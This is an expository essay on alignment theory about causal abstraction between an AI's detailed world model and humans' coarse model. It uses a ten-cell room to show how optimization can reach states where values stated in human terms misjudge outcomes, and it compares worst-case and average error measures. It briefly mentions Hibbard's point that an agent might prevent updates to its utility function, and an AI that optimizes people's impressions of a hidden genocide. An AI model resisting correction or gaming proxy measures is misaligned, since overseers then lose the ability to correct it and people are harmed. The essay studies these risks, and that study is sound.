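# Optimization pressure toward states where a human-AI causal abstraction fails

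## Causal models, abstraction maps and values stated in human terms

A causal abstraction is a map between a detailed causal model of a system and a coarser one, in which each action in the detailed model has effects that correspond to those of its counterpart in the coarse model. Scientists rely on something like this when they describe a gas by its pressure instead of its molecules. The idea matters for AI safety because an advanced AI may come to model the world in far finer detail than people do, while people describe what they want (health, comfort, a house with working plumbing) in their own coarse terms. Such an AI would use its own model to predict outcomes but evaluate them in people's terms.

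Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out when a coarse model faithfully represents a detailed one, mostly without considering what people value. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want, have asked where human values would fit in a machine's model of the world, but they have rarely used the formal theory of abstraction. The full argument requires both bodies of work.

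### Variables, equations and interventions

The formal tool is the structural causal model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses a simple version. A model has variables, each with a range of possible values. Exogenous variables represent factors outside the model, like the weather around a house. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that fixes its value from the values of other variables. A context is a full setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, a context determines a unique value for every endogenous variable, which can be found by solving the equations in causal order.

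An intervention sets some endogenous variables by force. Formally, it strikes out the equations of those variables, puts constants in their place, and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose someone pushes a thermometer's needle to 21 °C. The needle's equation is gone, but the equation for the air never mentioned the needle, so the room stays as cold as it was. ("Action" and "intervention" mean the same thing in what follows.)

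A model also has a set of allowed interventions, which are the ones the modeller cares about or the ones somebody can carry out. Whether a coarse model can replace a detailed one depends on this set. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has a variable for who won and three vote totals, one for each group of 33 voters who respond to the advertisements alike. If the only allowed interventions are running or not running advertisements, the coarse model works. If someone can also force voter 3 to vote in favour, it is unclear which intervention in the coarse model this corresponds to, because that model has no variables for individual votes.

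### A room with ten cells of air

Most of the argument can be illustrated with a closed room whose air is divided into ten cells. The low-level model, M_L, has a variable for the temperature of each cell, one for a water pipe that runs through cell 10 and bursts if that cell drops below freezing, and one for the comfort of a person sitting in cell 5. The human's high-level model, M_H, has one temperature for the whole room, and in that model 21 °C means comfort and intact pipes. The abstraction map, τ, takes a state of M_L and returns the mean of the ten cell temperatures.

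All three settings in the table below come out at 21 °C.

| Setting | Cell 1 | Cells 2–9 | Cell 10 | Mean (τ) | Person in cell 5 | Pipe in cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | comfortable | intact |
| Cold corner | 25 °C | 25 °C | −15 °C | 21 °C | comfortable, a little warm | burst |
| Hot corner | 246 °C | −4 °C | −4 °C | 21 °C | freezing | burst |

The example is based on a remark in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) that when we set a room to 70 °F, we do not usually consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the mean kinetic energy comes out right. The example adds the cells, the pipe and the numbers. The map is reasonable because temperature is a measure of average kinetic energy, and in an ordinary room with an ordinary radiator, people can learn nearly everything they want to know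 from the mean.

The low-level model M_L differs between uses of the theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that a scientist's low-level model approximates a ground truth that nobody can access, whereas in work on understanding neural networks the low-level model is the network itself, whose weights are all known. A third case is an AI that plans with its own world model. The AI has M_L, people have M_H, and neither can directly inspect the other's model. Assuming that M_L is accurate simplifies the analysis, because any error must then lie in τ or M_H.

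### When two routes give the same answer

Start from a low-level action and a low-level context, and ask which high-level state results. There are two ways to find out. One is to let the action play out in M_L and then describe the outcome with τ. The other is to translate first: a map ω turns the low-level action into the high-level action it carries out, a companion map τ_U does the same for the context, and M_H gives the result. Beckers and Halpern call M_H a τ-abstraction of M_L if the two routes agree for every allowed action a and every context u:

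τ(M_L(u, a)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(a))

They also require that τ map at least one low-level state to every state of M_H, and that the allowed high-level actions be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

The map τ determines ω. Applying τ to every low-level state compatible with a low-level action gives a set of high-level states. If that set is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level action, ω returns that action. Otherwise ω is undefined. In the room, setting all ten cells translates into setting the mean. Setting cell 1 alone to 21 °C does not translate into any high-level action. If every cell can range from −50 °C to 300 °C, the mean could still lie anywhere between −42.9 °C and 272.1 °C, and no setting of the room's temperature matches that range. Setting cell 1 alone is only part of an intervention on the high-level variable, and the allowed set must exclude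 it.

With the mean as the only high-level variable, the room passes the test for every setting of the ten cells, so the abstraction is exact. Averaging the cells after the action gives 21 °C, and so does translating the action into "set the mean to 21 °C" and running M_H. This is true in both the even room and the cold-corner room, where the pipe has burst.

If τ also maps the state of the pipe, the equation fails for the cold-corner room. M_L followed by τ gives 21 °C and a burst pipe, while ω followed by M_H gives 21 °C and an intact one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general condition that two low-level values sharing a high-level value must have the same effects on everything downstream. The even room and the cold-corner room violate this condition because they have the same mean temperature but only one has a burst pipe. The abstraction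 is exact again if the only allowed actions are those that bring all ten cells to the same temperature.

An abstraction is therefore exact only relative to a set of allowed actions, and that set may be too small to make the verdict meaningful. Beckers and Halpern show this for a definition that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. That definition let the modeller choose ω separately and compared probability distributions over outcomes, so it placed no constraint on contexts with probability zero. Suppose two unrelated models allow only the action of doing nothing, and each has a single context with probability one. Each model then ends up in one state, and a τ that maps every state of one model to the other's one state satisfies the definition. This works in both directions, so the models count as abstractions of each other, because the definition checks only one action and one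 context. Beckers and Halpern's own definition prevents this by requiring agreement in every context and deriving ω from τ, but the set of allowed actions is still an input.

For a scientist that is a reasonable division of labour, since she knows which experiments she can run. It is less comfortable when the agent is a machine with more options than the people who wrote the list of allowed actions. Somebody with a radiator can only make rooms that are roughly even, but an agent with a separate vent in each cell can make any room in the table. If the list was written for the radiator, a proof of exactness does not cover two of the three rooms.

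Beckers and colleagues maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions, for which the two routes give nearly the same result. One of their examples is a model that reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to two variables, one of which has a state corresponding to El Niño. Its predictions were informative and close to the real outcomes, but not exact.

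### Locating human values in another model

A person who wants a comfortable room has preferences over states of M_H, which a function V can represent by giving 21 °C a high score. The AI plans over states of M_L, which are lists of ten temperatures and a value for the pipe, so V does not apply to them directly. The obvious fix is to translate the list with τ and score the result, using V(τ(s)) as the value of a low-level state s.

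In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses this construction for an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, its ontology. He asks what becomes of the goal when the agent adopts a better model. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it moves to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how to score a state. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Goals could instead be defined over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which remain defined under any change of model. He rejects this option because the people who build the agent care about the world, and an input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

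His own proposal is a function φ that maps states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the old utility function U carries over as U∘φ, which applies φ and then U. The function is stochastic, so it can map a new state to a probability distribution over old ones. He chooses φ, along with a map in the opposite direction, so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would observe.

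De Blanc tested the method on a toy example in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to be at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. He ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times and found several local optima. In the best one, the two ends mapped to the two ends, the new middle position mapped to each of the two old middle positions with probability of about one half, and all the utility went to the right-hand end, as intuition suggests. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The corridor is also an easier case than a goal like "comfort", because the right-hand end exists in both models and the agent can see it.

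Alignment researchers now mostly discuss the version with two parties, human and machine, usually called the pointers problem, a name John Wentworth gave it. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) models the human as an idealized reasoner who maximizes expected utility. That utility depends on latent variables, which the person infers but never observes directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People care about the real state of these things, so optimizing their impressions is not enough. Yet the variables belong to a human model and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

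He considers two simple fixes. In the first, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. But people will rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without, and the AI may conclude that they dislike mass graves in the news rather than genocide itself. In the second, the AI describes its possible actions and people rank those. The consequences must then be predicted with the human model, which may be too weak to foresee them or may lack the concepts needed to describe them, as a premodern thinker's model might have had no concept of genetic engineering. The AI must therefore either plan with the human's model and predict less accurately than it could, or plan with its own, in which the variables that human values depend on may be undefined.

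Abram Demski doubts that translation is quite the right frame. Demski (2021), *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses the example of depression, which people treat as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that knows all the linked phenomena might have no variable for "depression". It should neither persuade people that they are cured nor fall back on the cruder human picture. There may be no good translation between the two, and Demski would like a system to fail gracefully in that case instead of using the best bad translation. He suggests that the AI use models that, by humans' own standards, track the things they care about, much as a patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own. This changes who vouches for the map but still relies on one, since the AI's estimate of how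 depressed someone is remains a function of its own detailed states, and that function can be wrong.

Wentworth also holds a more hopeful view. In the interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, because only a little of the information about any part of the world survives at a distance. *Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes part of this in theorems that give conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variables are a function of another agent's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. It also cites the large amount of human-interpretable structure in today's neural networks as evidence of convergence. If the hypothesis is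 right, an AI will probably have a concept close to "comfortable room", and the ghosts are an exception. But the AI's concept may still differ somewhat from ours, and having it doesn't determine how the AI behaves when it starts optimizing for it.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. Test scores may be a fair guide to what pupils know until a school starts teaching to the test. Demski treats the law as the background assumption that makes the pointers problem hard, because it implies that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize.

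"Almost never" allows exceptions, and "approximate" can mean several things. Suppose τ is nearly right for every room people have ever heated, and an agent with ten vents searches for the room that scores highest under V(τ(s)). What would people need to know about how small the error in τ is, and over which actions, before they could safely live in the room the agent picks?

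## Errors of prediction and errors of translation

How small the error has to be depends on which error people measure. The human model can predict the wrong state of the pipe, or τ can give a correct reading that leaves out what people care about. These failures have different causes, and the theory of causal abstraction covers only one of them.

Separating them takes three numbers for each action a in a context u. M_L is still accurate, so M_L(u, a) is what really happens.

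- The predicted value, P = V(M_H(τ_U(u), ω(a))), is the value that the human model forecasts.
- The translated value, T = V(τ(M_L(u, a))), is the value of the real outcome as τ describes it.
- The true value, U, is the value people would give the real outcome if they understood it. (It has nothing to do with the subscript in τ_U or with de Blanc's utility function.)

The gap between what the human model promises and what people get is P − U. Adding and subtracting T splits it in two:

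P − U = (P − T) + (T − U)

P − T is the prediction error and T − U is the translation error.

### Five rooms

In an example with invented scores, the person in cell 5 gives 60 points for being comfortable and 40 for a working pipe. The map τ now outputs both the mean temperature and the state of the pipe. M_H predicts that the pipe holds whenever the mean is above freezing. V gives 40 points for an intact pipe and 60 for a mean between 19 °C and 23 °C, because M_H represents comfort only as a mean in that range.

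If one cell is at 255 °C and the other nine are at −5 °C, the mean is (255 − 45) / 10 = 21 °C. The human model predicts a comfortable room with intact pipes, so P is 100. But the pipe in cell 10 freezes and bursts. τ's output includes the burst pipe, so T is 60, and the 40-point difference between P and T is prediction error. τ also outputs a temperature of 21 °C, which V counts as comfortable, although the person is sitting in air at −5 °C. Moving to another cell would not help, because the only one above freezing is at 255 °C. The true value is therefore 0, and the other 60 points are translation error.

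| Room | Cell temperatures | Mean | P | T | U | P − T | T − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all at 21 °C | 21 °C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold corner | cell 10 at −15 °C, the rest at 25 °C | 21 °C | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Oven, pipe frozen | cell 1 at 255 °C, the rest at −5 °C | 21 °C | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Oven, pipe safe | cell 1 at 201 °C, the rest at 1 °C | 21 °C | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
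| Warm chair | cell 5 at 21 °C, the rest at 13 °C | 13.8 °C | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | −60 |

Either error can occur without the other, and each can be positive or negative. The warm chair, like a heater under a desk, keeps the person comfortable in a cold room, but τ scores this state 60 points too low. An agent that trusts τ would pass over a cheap way of keeping someone warm, which is a much milder failure than freezing them. Errors with opposite signs can also partly cancel, which hides their size. If cell 10 of the warm-chair room falls to −5 °C, P is 40, T is 0 and U is 60. The prediction error is 40 and the translation error is −60, so the total error is only −20.

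A version of this split appears in research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues study two causal models of the same choice, such as two departments' models of one advertising campaign. Their "interventional consistency error" is the gap between the two routes, measured on the reward. Their "reward discrepancy" is the distortion that translation adds to the reward. They prove that an action's expected reward in the detailed model differs from its counterpart's in the coarse model by at most the sum of these two errors. In reinforcement learning, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives a similar bound, with one part for errors about the reward and another for errors about the next state.

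Zennaro and colleagues assume that both models contain the reward as a variable, so anyone with the detailed model can look up the true reward. But an AI's M_L may contain no variable for how much people would like an outcome.

### Planning in the human model or in the AI's own

An AI built to satisfy V could plan in either model. If it plans in the human model M_H, it translates each available action with ω, runs M_H on the result and picks the action with the highest P. This exposes it to both errors. All four rooms with a mean of 21 °C translate into "set the mean to 21 °C", so it scores each of them 100 and has no reason to prefer the even one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* extends the theory of abstraction to maps like ω, which give actions with different effects the same high-level counterpart. Even with that extension, any definite forecast about the pipe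 will be wrong in two of the four rooms.

An agent that sees the world only through an abstraction can lose reward even if the abstraction represents every reward correctly. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, using a four-state example where the abstraction merges two states. Neither of the merged states gives any reward, so merging them causes no error about rewards. But the best action differs between them, and an agent that cannot tell them apart chooses correctly half the time. Each wrong choice reduces its chance of reaching a state that gives reward from then on. Its losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes, while those of a standard algorithm that sees all four states grow only with about the square root of the time played.

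The M_L planner runs its own detailed model, applies τ to the outcome and picks the action with the highest T. It predicts the burst pipes and rejects both rooms that have them. It still gives 100 to both the even room and the room where the person sits at 1 °C. If M_L is accurate, this agent makes only translation errors.

De Blanc's agent works this way after its ontological crisis, with φ in the role of τ. Bill Hibbard proposed a related design in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent learns a model of its environment, and its designers describe the objects they care about in terms it can match to objects in that model. He wanted to stop agents from deluding themselves by tampering with their observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he acknowledges that a utility function computed this way only approximates what the designers intended, and that errors in the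 agent's model carry over into it. So an inaccurate M_L adds a third error, the difference between the T the agent forecasts and the real one. Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to keep updating its model and its utility function as it learns, but he notes that the agent might calculate that it would score higher on its current utility function if it prevented the updates.

The two ways of planning can also be combined. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a quick, coarse simulator to shortlist options and a slow, detailed one to choose among them. In its test, a learner had to pick which community to lock down during an epidemic. The learner tried the options in the coarse simulator, dropped those that trailed the best by more than a set margin, and experimented with the rest in the detailed simulator.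 With a small enough margin, it lost less reward while learning than a standard algorithm that used only the detailed simulator. The test favoured this method because the best option in the coarse simulator matched the best one in the detailed simulator. The theory calls for a margin of twice the sum of the interventional consistency error and the reward discrepancy, and Dyer and colleagues concede that this number may be unknown. True value was at least simple in this test, since the learner only had to keep infections down.

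### What an exact abstraction leaves out

If M_H is an exact abstraction, the two routes end in the same high-level state, and applying V to that state gives T = P. Prediction error is therefore zero for every allowed action, whatever people value. If M_H is an approximate abstraction, the two routes never end more than a distance α apart, and V changes by at most L points per unit of distance, then prediction error is at most Lα.

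This comparison does not involve U. The real outcome enters only through τ, so anything τ drops can vary without affecting the agreement. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes exact consistency as meaning that using the high-level model loses no predictive accuracy. That accuracy concerns only high-level variables, so a forecast of a room's mean temperature can be perfect even if a person in the room is freezing.

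For example, suppose the vents in the room cannot cool any cell below freezing. Then the pipe never bursts, M_H always predicts the mean and the pipe's state correctly, and the abstraction is exact for everything the agent can do. The agent can still produce a room with one cell at 201 °C and nine at 1 °C, which has a translation error of 60.

Removing this translation error requires changing τ. Because τ gives the even room and the room at 1 °C the same description, any V must give them the same score. Their true values are 100 and 40, so that score is off by at least 30 for one of them. In general, if two outcomes have the same description under τ and their true values differ by d, the translation error is at least d/2 for at least one of them.

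Suppose someone does, so that τ's output now also includes whether the person in cell 5 is comfortable, and V bases its 60 points on that variable. For the room at 1 °C, T falls from 100 to 40, which equals U, so the translation error is gone. But M_H still predicts comfort from the mean, so P is still 100 and the prediction error is now 60. The total error is still 60 because P and U have not changed. The M_L planner now rejects the room, but the M_H planner does no better until somebody improves M_H.

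Prediction error can also be turned into translation error. The first version of τ reports only the mean and is exact for every setting of the cells. Under that version, the room with nine cells at −5 °C has no prediction error, since neither T nor P takes account of the burst pipe, and all 100 points are translation error. So someone who judges an abstraction only by whether the two routes agree can improve its score by making τ report less. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which a laboratory has an abstraction with a consistency error of about 0.385 and considers replacing it with a single-state model. The single-state model has a lower error but carries no information.

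Two methods in the literature can both leave out differences that matter to people. De Blanc chooses φ without using the utility function, so a difference that matters to people but affects neither the agent's movements nor its sensors would not influence the choice. Beckers and colleagues come closer to including human priorities, because they let the researcher decide how to measure the distance between high-level states. A researcher who does not care about errors in predicting gender can give that variable a weight of zero, but she can only weight variables that τ has kept. Even an exact abstraction does not guarantee a good choice in the coarse model, since Zennaro and colleagues show that the best action in the detailed model need not translate into the best one in the coarse model.

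### Whether true value exists

Translation error makes sense only if U does. U seems to make sense for the room, because the person will give a verdict after sitting in cell 5 for a minute or seeing the ten temperatures. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the general idea that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would favour it after some idealizing process, such as learning all the relevant facts. Some of his cases are as simple as the room. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a robot without consciousness, built by aliens. Alfred's goal is clear, but he is missing one fact, and he would stop caring in this way if he knew it.

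Most outcomes affect several people, who may disagree about them. If the person in cell 5 likes 21 °C and someone in cell 1 likes 18 °C, a single score for the room needs a rule for combining their scores, and choosing that rule is a value judgement. Carlsmith finds a similar problem within one person. People have conflicting desires and intuitions rather than a utility function, and some process has to turn these desires and intuitions into consistent values. One proposal is to imagine many copies of the person who argue, trade and vote until they settle the matter, but somebody must first choose the voting rules.

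It is also unclear how much reflection counts as understanding. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If understanding includes reading the novel, her true values are egoistic, and after reading it she would agree. The order of experiences may matter too, since someone who eventually read every book could end up with different values depending on which came first. She cannot settle this by picking the process she prefers now, because she may be torn about that too. She also cannot leave the choice to her idealized self, because someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her approve of the brainwashing.

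People lack even the concepts to understand some outcomes. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he has no idea how to think about. The nearest comparisons are happiness and abstract jazz. He could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but the galaxy-brained version insists that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether there is an answer to who is right. Even describing such a world to people requires translating a vast low-level state into words they can follow and choosing which details to keep. τ was supposed to provide that translation. U compares τ with a richer map, but that map also omits details.

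Wentworth states the sceptic's case in *The Pointers Problem*. Because values take their inputs from a human model, he calls talk of their "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. He also points out that the complaint that the AI in the hidden genocide optimized people's estimate of value, and missed the real thing, assumes that there is a real thing. Translation error rests on the same assumption. If the sceptic is right about some outcome, T − U is undefined there, so no theorem can bound it.

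But the sceptic's case is much weaker for ordinary outcomes, because an AI will probably share our concepts of them if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right. Carlsmith allows that different idealizing processes may converge, or at least overlap, since few of his possible selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could. He adds that a concept with vague boundaries can still be useful, since there are bald people even if nobody can say exactly who qualifies. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx gives a different reply. People care about far more than their behaviour can reveal, so an AI must predict the rest from a small sample. He argues that human values have a structure, which would give an AI some basis for extending them to new cases, though the structure may not cover outcomes that nobody can conceive of.

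A workable compromise is to let U be a range, from the lowest to the highest score that people would give an outcome under the various sensible ways of informing them and letting them reflect. Deciding which ways are sensible still involves a value judgement, but a milder one than naming a single correct process. Translation error is then at least the distance from T to the range. For the room at 1 °C the range is narrow, because reflection does not make people enjoy sitting in the cold, and τ is wrong by about 60 points whichever process is used. For the world of mirrors the range may cover most of the scale, so the error could be close to zero or very large, and studying τ further would not settle which.

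An AI with a much better model than ours is the most likely to be able to bring about worlds where the abstraction between the two models fails. That is a reason to build it to prefer outcomes that people can already judge. Carlsmith calls the puppies "a pretty safe bet" because he can see their appeal himself.

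## Worst-case and average-case measures of abstraction error

The theory of causal abstraction covers only prediction error, which it measures in several ways. Most of these measures start from the distance between the high-level states that the two routes reach for one action in one context. The distances for all actions and contexts then have to be combined into one number. The largest distance can be a hundred times the average, and the average poorly predicts the errors of an agent that picks its own actions.

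### Four definitions

Call the distance for an action a in a context u the gap, e:

e(u, a) = d( τ(M_L(u, a)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(a)) )

Here d is whatever measure of distance between high-level states the modeller has chosen. Beckers and colleagues combine the gaps in four ways. The strictest is the worst-case distance:

min over τ_U of [ max over a and u of e(u, a) ]

The maximum runs over every allowed low-level action and every context. If the result is at most α, M_H is an approximate abstraction of M_L with error α, and if it is zero, the abstraction is exact. The minimum lets the modeller translate contexts in whichever way makes the models agree best. Beckers and colleagues include it because they think this translation plays no major role, which is reasonable for a scientist comparing two models. But an agent that observes the context and plans in M_H must use one particular translation,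 and if it uses a worse one, its errors can exceed the worst-case distance.

The allowed actions can set several variables at once, which matters because some errors appear only then. An older measure, the structural intervention distance of Peters and Bühlmann, counts the pairs of variables for which setting the first has a different effect on the second in the two models. Beckers and colleagues object that it considers one intervened variable at a time and counts disagreements without measuring their size. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two doors are open, and a model of the building predicts that it never sounds. If both doors are normally shut, opening either one alone leaves the alarm silent in both the model and the building, so the count is zero even though the model is wrong when both doors are open.

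The other three definitions need a probability for each context. The context-averaged distance keeps the maximum over actions but takes an average over contexts:

min over τ_U of [ max over a of Σ_u Pr(u) · e(u, a) ]

τ_U must now also map the probabilities of the low-level contexts to those of the high-level ones. Suppose frost outside a house bursts a pipe on one night in a hundred, regardless of the heating, and M_H leaves frost out. The worst-case distance counts the full error from a burst pipe, while the context-averaged distance counts a hundredth of it.

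Some people may not mind small errors and want to know only how often a serious one occurs. For them there is the large-error probability, where β is the size at which an error becomes serious:

max over a of Pr{ u : e(u, a) ≥ β }

Beckers and colleagues state this one for two models that differ only in their equations, and add that the version for abstractions is analogous.

The last definition also averages over the different ways of carrying out a high-level action. It needs an intervention distribution, Pr_I(a | b), which is the probability that someone who performs the high-level action b does so by means of the low-level action a. The implementation-averaged distance is then:

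min over τ_U of [ max over b of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_a Pr_I(a | b) · e(u, a) ]

Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an average-case measure. First, the point of an abstraction is often to set aside rare low-level cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Second, people often know which high-level action they performed without knowing in detail how it came about. In the paper's example, people can usually ignore the possibility of a superheated corner in a room, because a heater with a fan circulates the air and most likely leaves the temperature fairly uniform.

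### Who settles the details

In the ten-cell room, suppose τ reports the mean temperature and the state of the pipe, and let d be 1 if the two routes disagree about the pipe and 0 otherwise. Take the high-level action "set the mean to 21 °C". Beckers and colleagues require every low-level action that translates into it to have nonzero probability, but the modeller can make that probability arbitrarily small. If a fan heater freezes cell 10 one time in a thousand, the average gap for this action is 0.001. The largest gap is 1, and the context-averaged and worst-case distances would both capture it.

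An agent with a separate vent in each cell can carry out the same high-level action in thousands of ways, and it chooses which one to use. The average gap of 0.001 is for fan heaters. If the agent finds the cold-corner room easier to produce, it will produce that room every time, and its average gap will be 1.

There is also no neutral distribution to use instead. If every setting of the ten cells with a mean of 21 °C and every cell between −50 °C and 300 °C were equally likely, cell 10 would freeze in about 48% of them. Two of the four measures in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* spread probability evenly like this when they translate a high-level action into low-level ones, and the paper warns that the result may be physically meaningless. It cites Rischel and Weichwald's proposal to add an explicit map from each high-level action to a low-level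 one. This map would help with a planning agent only if the agent had to follow it.

The implementation-averaged distance is therefore the right measure for some agents. If an AI can only send the number 21 to a thermostat that runs a fan heater, the heater determines the low-level details, so the average should use the heater's distribution over them. If the AI controls the vents, the measure should take the maximum over low-level actions.

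### What the agent can see

The same rule applies to contexts, which is less obvious because an agent does not choose its context. For example, a safe has 100 possible combinations, and somebody resets it at random every morning. The contexts are the 100 combinations, all equally likely, and the actions are the 100 numbers an agent can dial. In M_H the safe contains a prize, so dialling the right combination gives a reward of 1, but in M_L the safe is empty and the reward is always 0.

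For any given action, such as dialling 37, the models disagree only on days when that number is the combination, and then the gap is 1. The average gap is therefore 1/100 for every number on the dial, so the context-averaged distance is 0.01. Translating the contexts differently does not change this, because each number would still be the right one in exactly one high-level context. The large-error probability is also 0.01 for any threshold β above 0 and up to 1, while the worst-case distance is 1.

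For an agent that has to guess the combination, 0.01 is the correct average error, because it expects to win one day in a hundred and never wins. An agent that can see the combination and plans in M_H dials it every day, expects 1 and gets 0, so its error is always 1. If it learns only that the combination is one of ten, its best guess has a predicted value of 0.1, and its average error is 0.1. With 1,000 combinations, the context-averaged distance would fall to 0.001, but the error of the agent that sees the combination would still be 1. An agent that planned in an accurate M_L would know that the safe is empty and make no prediction error.

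The context-averaged distance fails here because it fixes the action first and then averages over contexts, whereas the agent looks at the context first and then picks the action. If o stands for what the agent observes, a measure that covers it is:

Σ_o Pr(o) · max over a of [ Σ_u Pr(u | o) · e(u, a) ]

This formula uses only elements of the four definitions but matches none of them. It takes the maximum inside the average over observations. If the agent sees nothing, there is only one possible observation, and the formula reduces to the context-averaged distance for the τ_U the agent uses. If the agent sees the whole context, the formula gives the average over contexts of the largest gap in each, which is 1 for the safe. More information never lowers the result, because an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

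The remaining average, over the context o, is legitimate only if the agent has to act in whatever context comes up. An agent that can wait for a context it likes, or influence the context by, for instance, bribing whoever resets the safe, is choosing the context as well as the action, so only the worst-case distance is adequate. In general, the measure has to take the maximum over whatever the agent chooses, and it can average only over things the agent neither controls nor observes.

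The rule therefore depends on the agent as well as on the two models. The same pair of models can have an acceptable error for an agent with no sensors and an unacceptable error once that agent has a camera.

### Maxima and averages in later work

Many later papers use the interventional consistency error, which Rischel introduced in 2020. For a set of high-level variables to intervene on and a disjoint set to observe, the error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the probability distributions that the two routes produce. This distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The overall error is the largest distance over all interventions and all such pairs of sets.

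*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) compares a detailed model of stress, smoking and lung cancer with a coarse model that omits stress. In the detailed model, 12% of non-smokers and 62% of smokers get cancer, while in the coarse model 20% and 70% do. The distance between the two models' predictions is about 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers, and the abstraction error is the larger of the two, 0.077. With Rischel's choice of distance, if one abstraction leads from an AI's model to an intermediate model and another leads from there to the human model, the error of the whole chain is at most the sum of the two errors.

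Rischel's error takes a maximum over interventions, but it can still miss failures that matter to a planning agent, because it compares distributions that already mix all the contexts together. It can hide even more than the context-averaged distance does. In a modified version of the safe, M_L gives a prize of 1 on days when the combination is 100, whatever number anyone dials, while M_H still predicts a prize of 1 for dialing the right combination. In both models, each number on the dial pays on one day in a hundred, so the distributions match and Rischel's error is exactly zero. An agent that plans with M_H and sees the combination expects 1 every day, but gets it on only one day in a hundred.

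Making the combination a variable in both models fixes this, because the combination is then no longer part of the unseen context. The maximum now includes interventions that set the combination and the dial together. In 99 of the 100 settings where the two match, M_H predicts a prize with certainty and M_L gives none, so the error takes its largest possible value. Anything the agent can observe should therefore be a variable in both models before anyone computes the error. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) keeps Rischel's maximum over sets of variables but does not specify the distance, and it defines the error for observing variables as well as for setting them.

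Methods for learning abstractions from data increasingly replace the maximum error over interventions with an average. According to the survey in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, the early work used the maximum, while several methods published in 2024 use the expected error, sometimes weighting every intervention equally. An average over a known list is easier to optimize, and it is a sensible objective for fitting a map to experiments that people have already run. The survey also notes that some interventions matter more than others in policy-making, for instance because a government is more likely to carry them out, and that the weights can reflect this. But someone has to fix the weights before the agent acts, and an agent whose priorities differ from the government's will concentrate on different interventions.

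Attempts to penalize maps that leave out too much also rely on averages. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas add a second term, for information loss, to rule out the single-state model with its zero error. The term compares the detailed model's distribution with the one reconstructed from the coarse model by spreading probability evenly over the states the map has merged. Dropping the stress variable from their example gives an error of zero and an information loss of about 0.44. But the term weighs each detail by how common it is when nobody intervenes, so a frozen corner that never occurs in ordinary rooms would add almost nothing to the penalty.

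Interpretability research usually measures abstraction error with an average. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general template in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the mean, to summarize the results. They mention that Beckers and colleagues use the maximum instead. One example in their paper, *Causal Abstraction*, is a coarse model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. It computes 15 + 17 as 10 + 10 = 20, while rounding down the true sum of 32 gives 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45% of combinations, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 4.5. Someone who chooses the numbers can always produce an error of 10.

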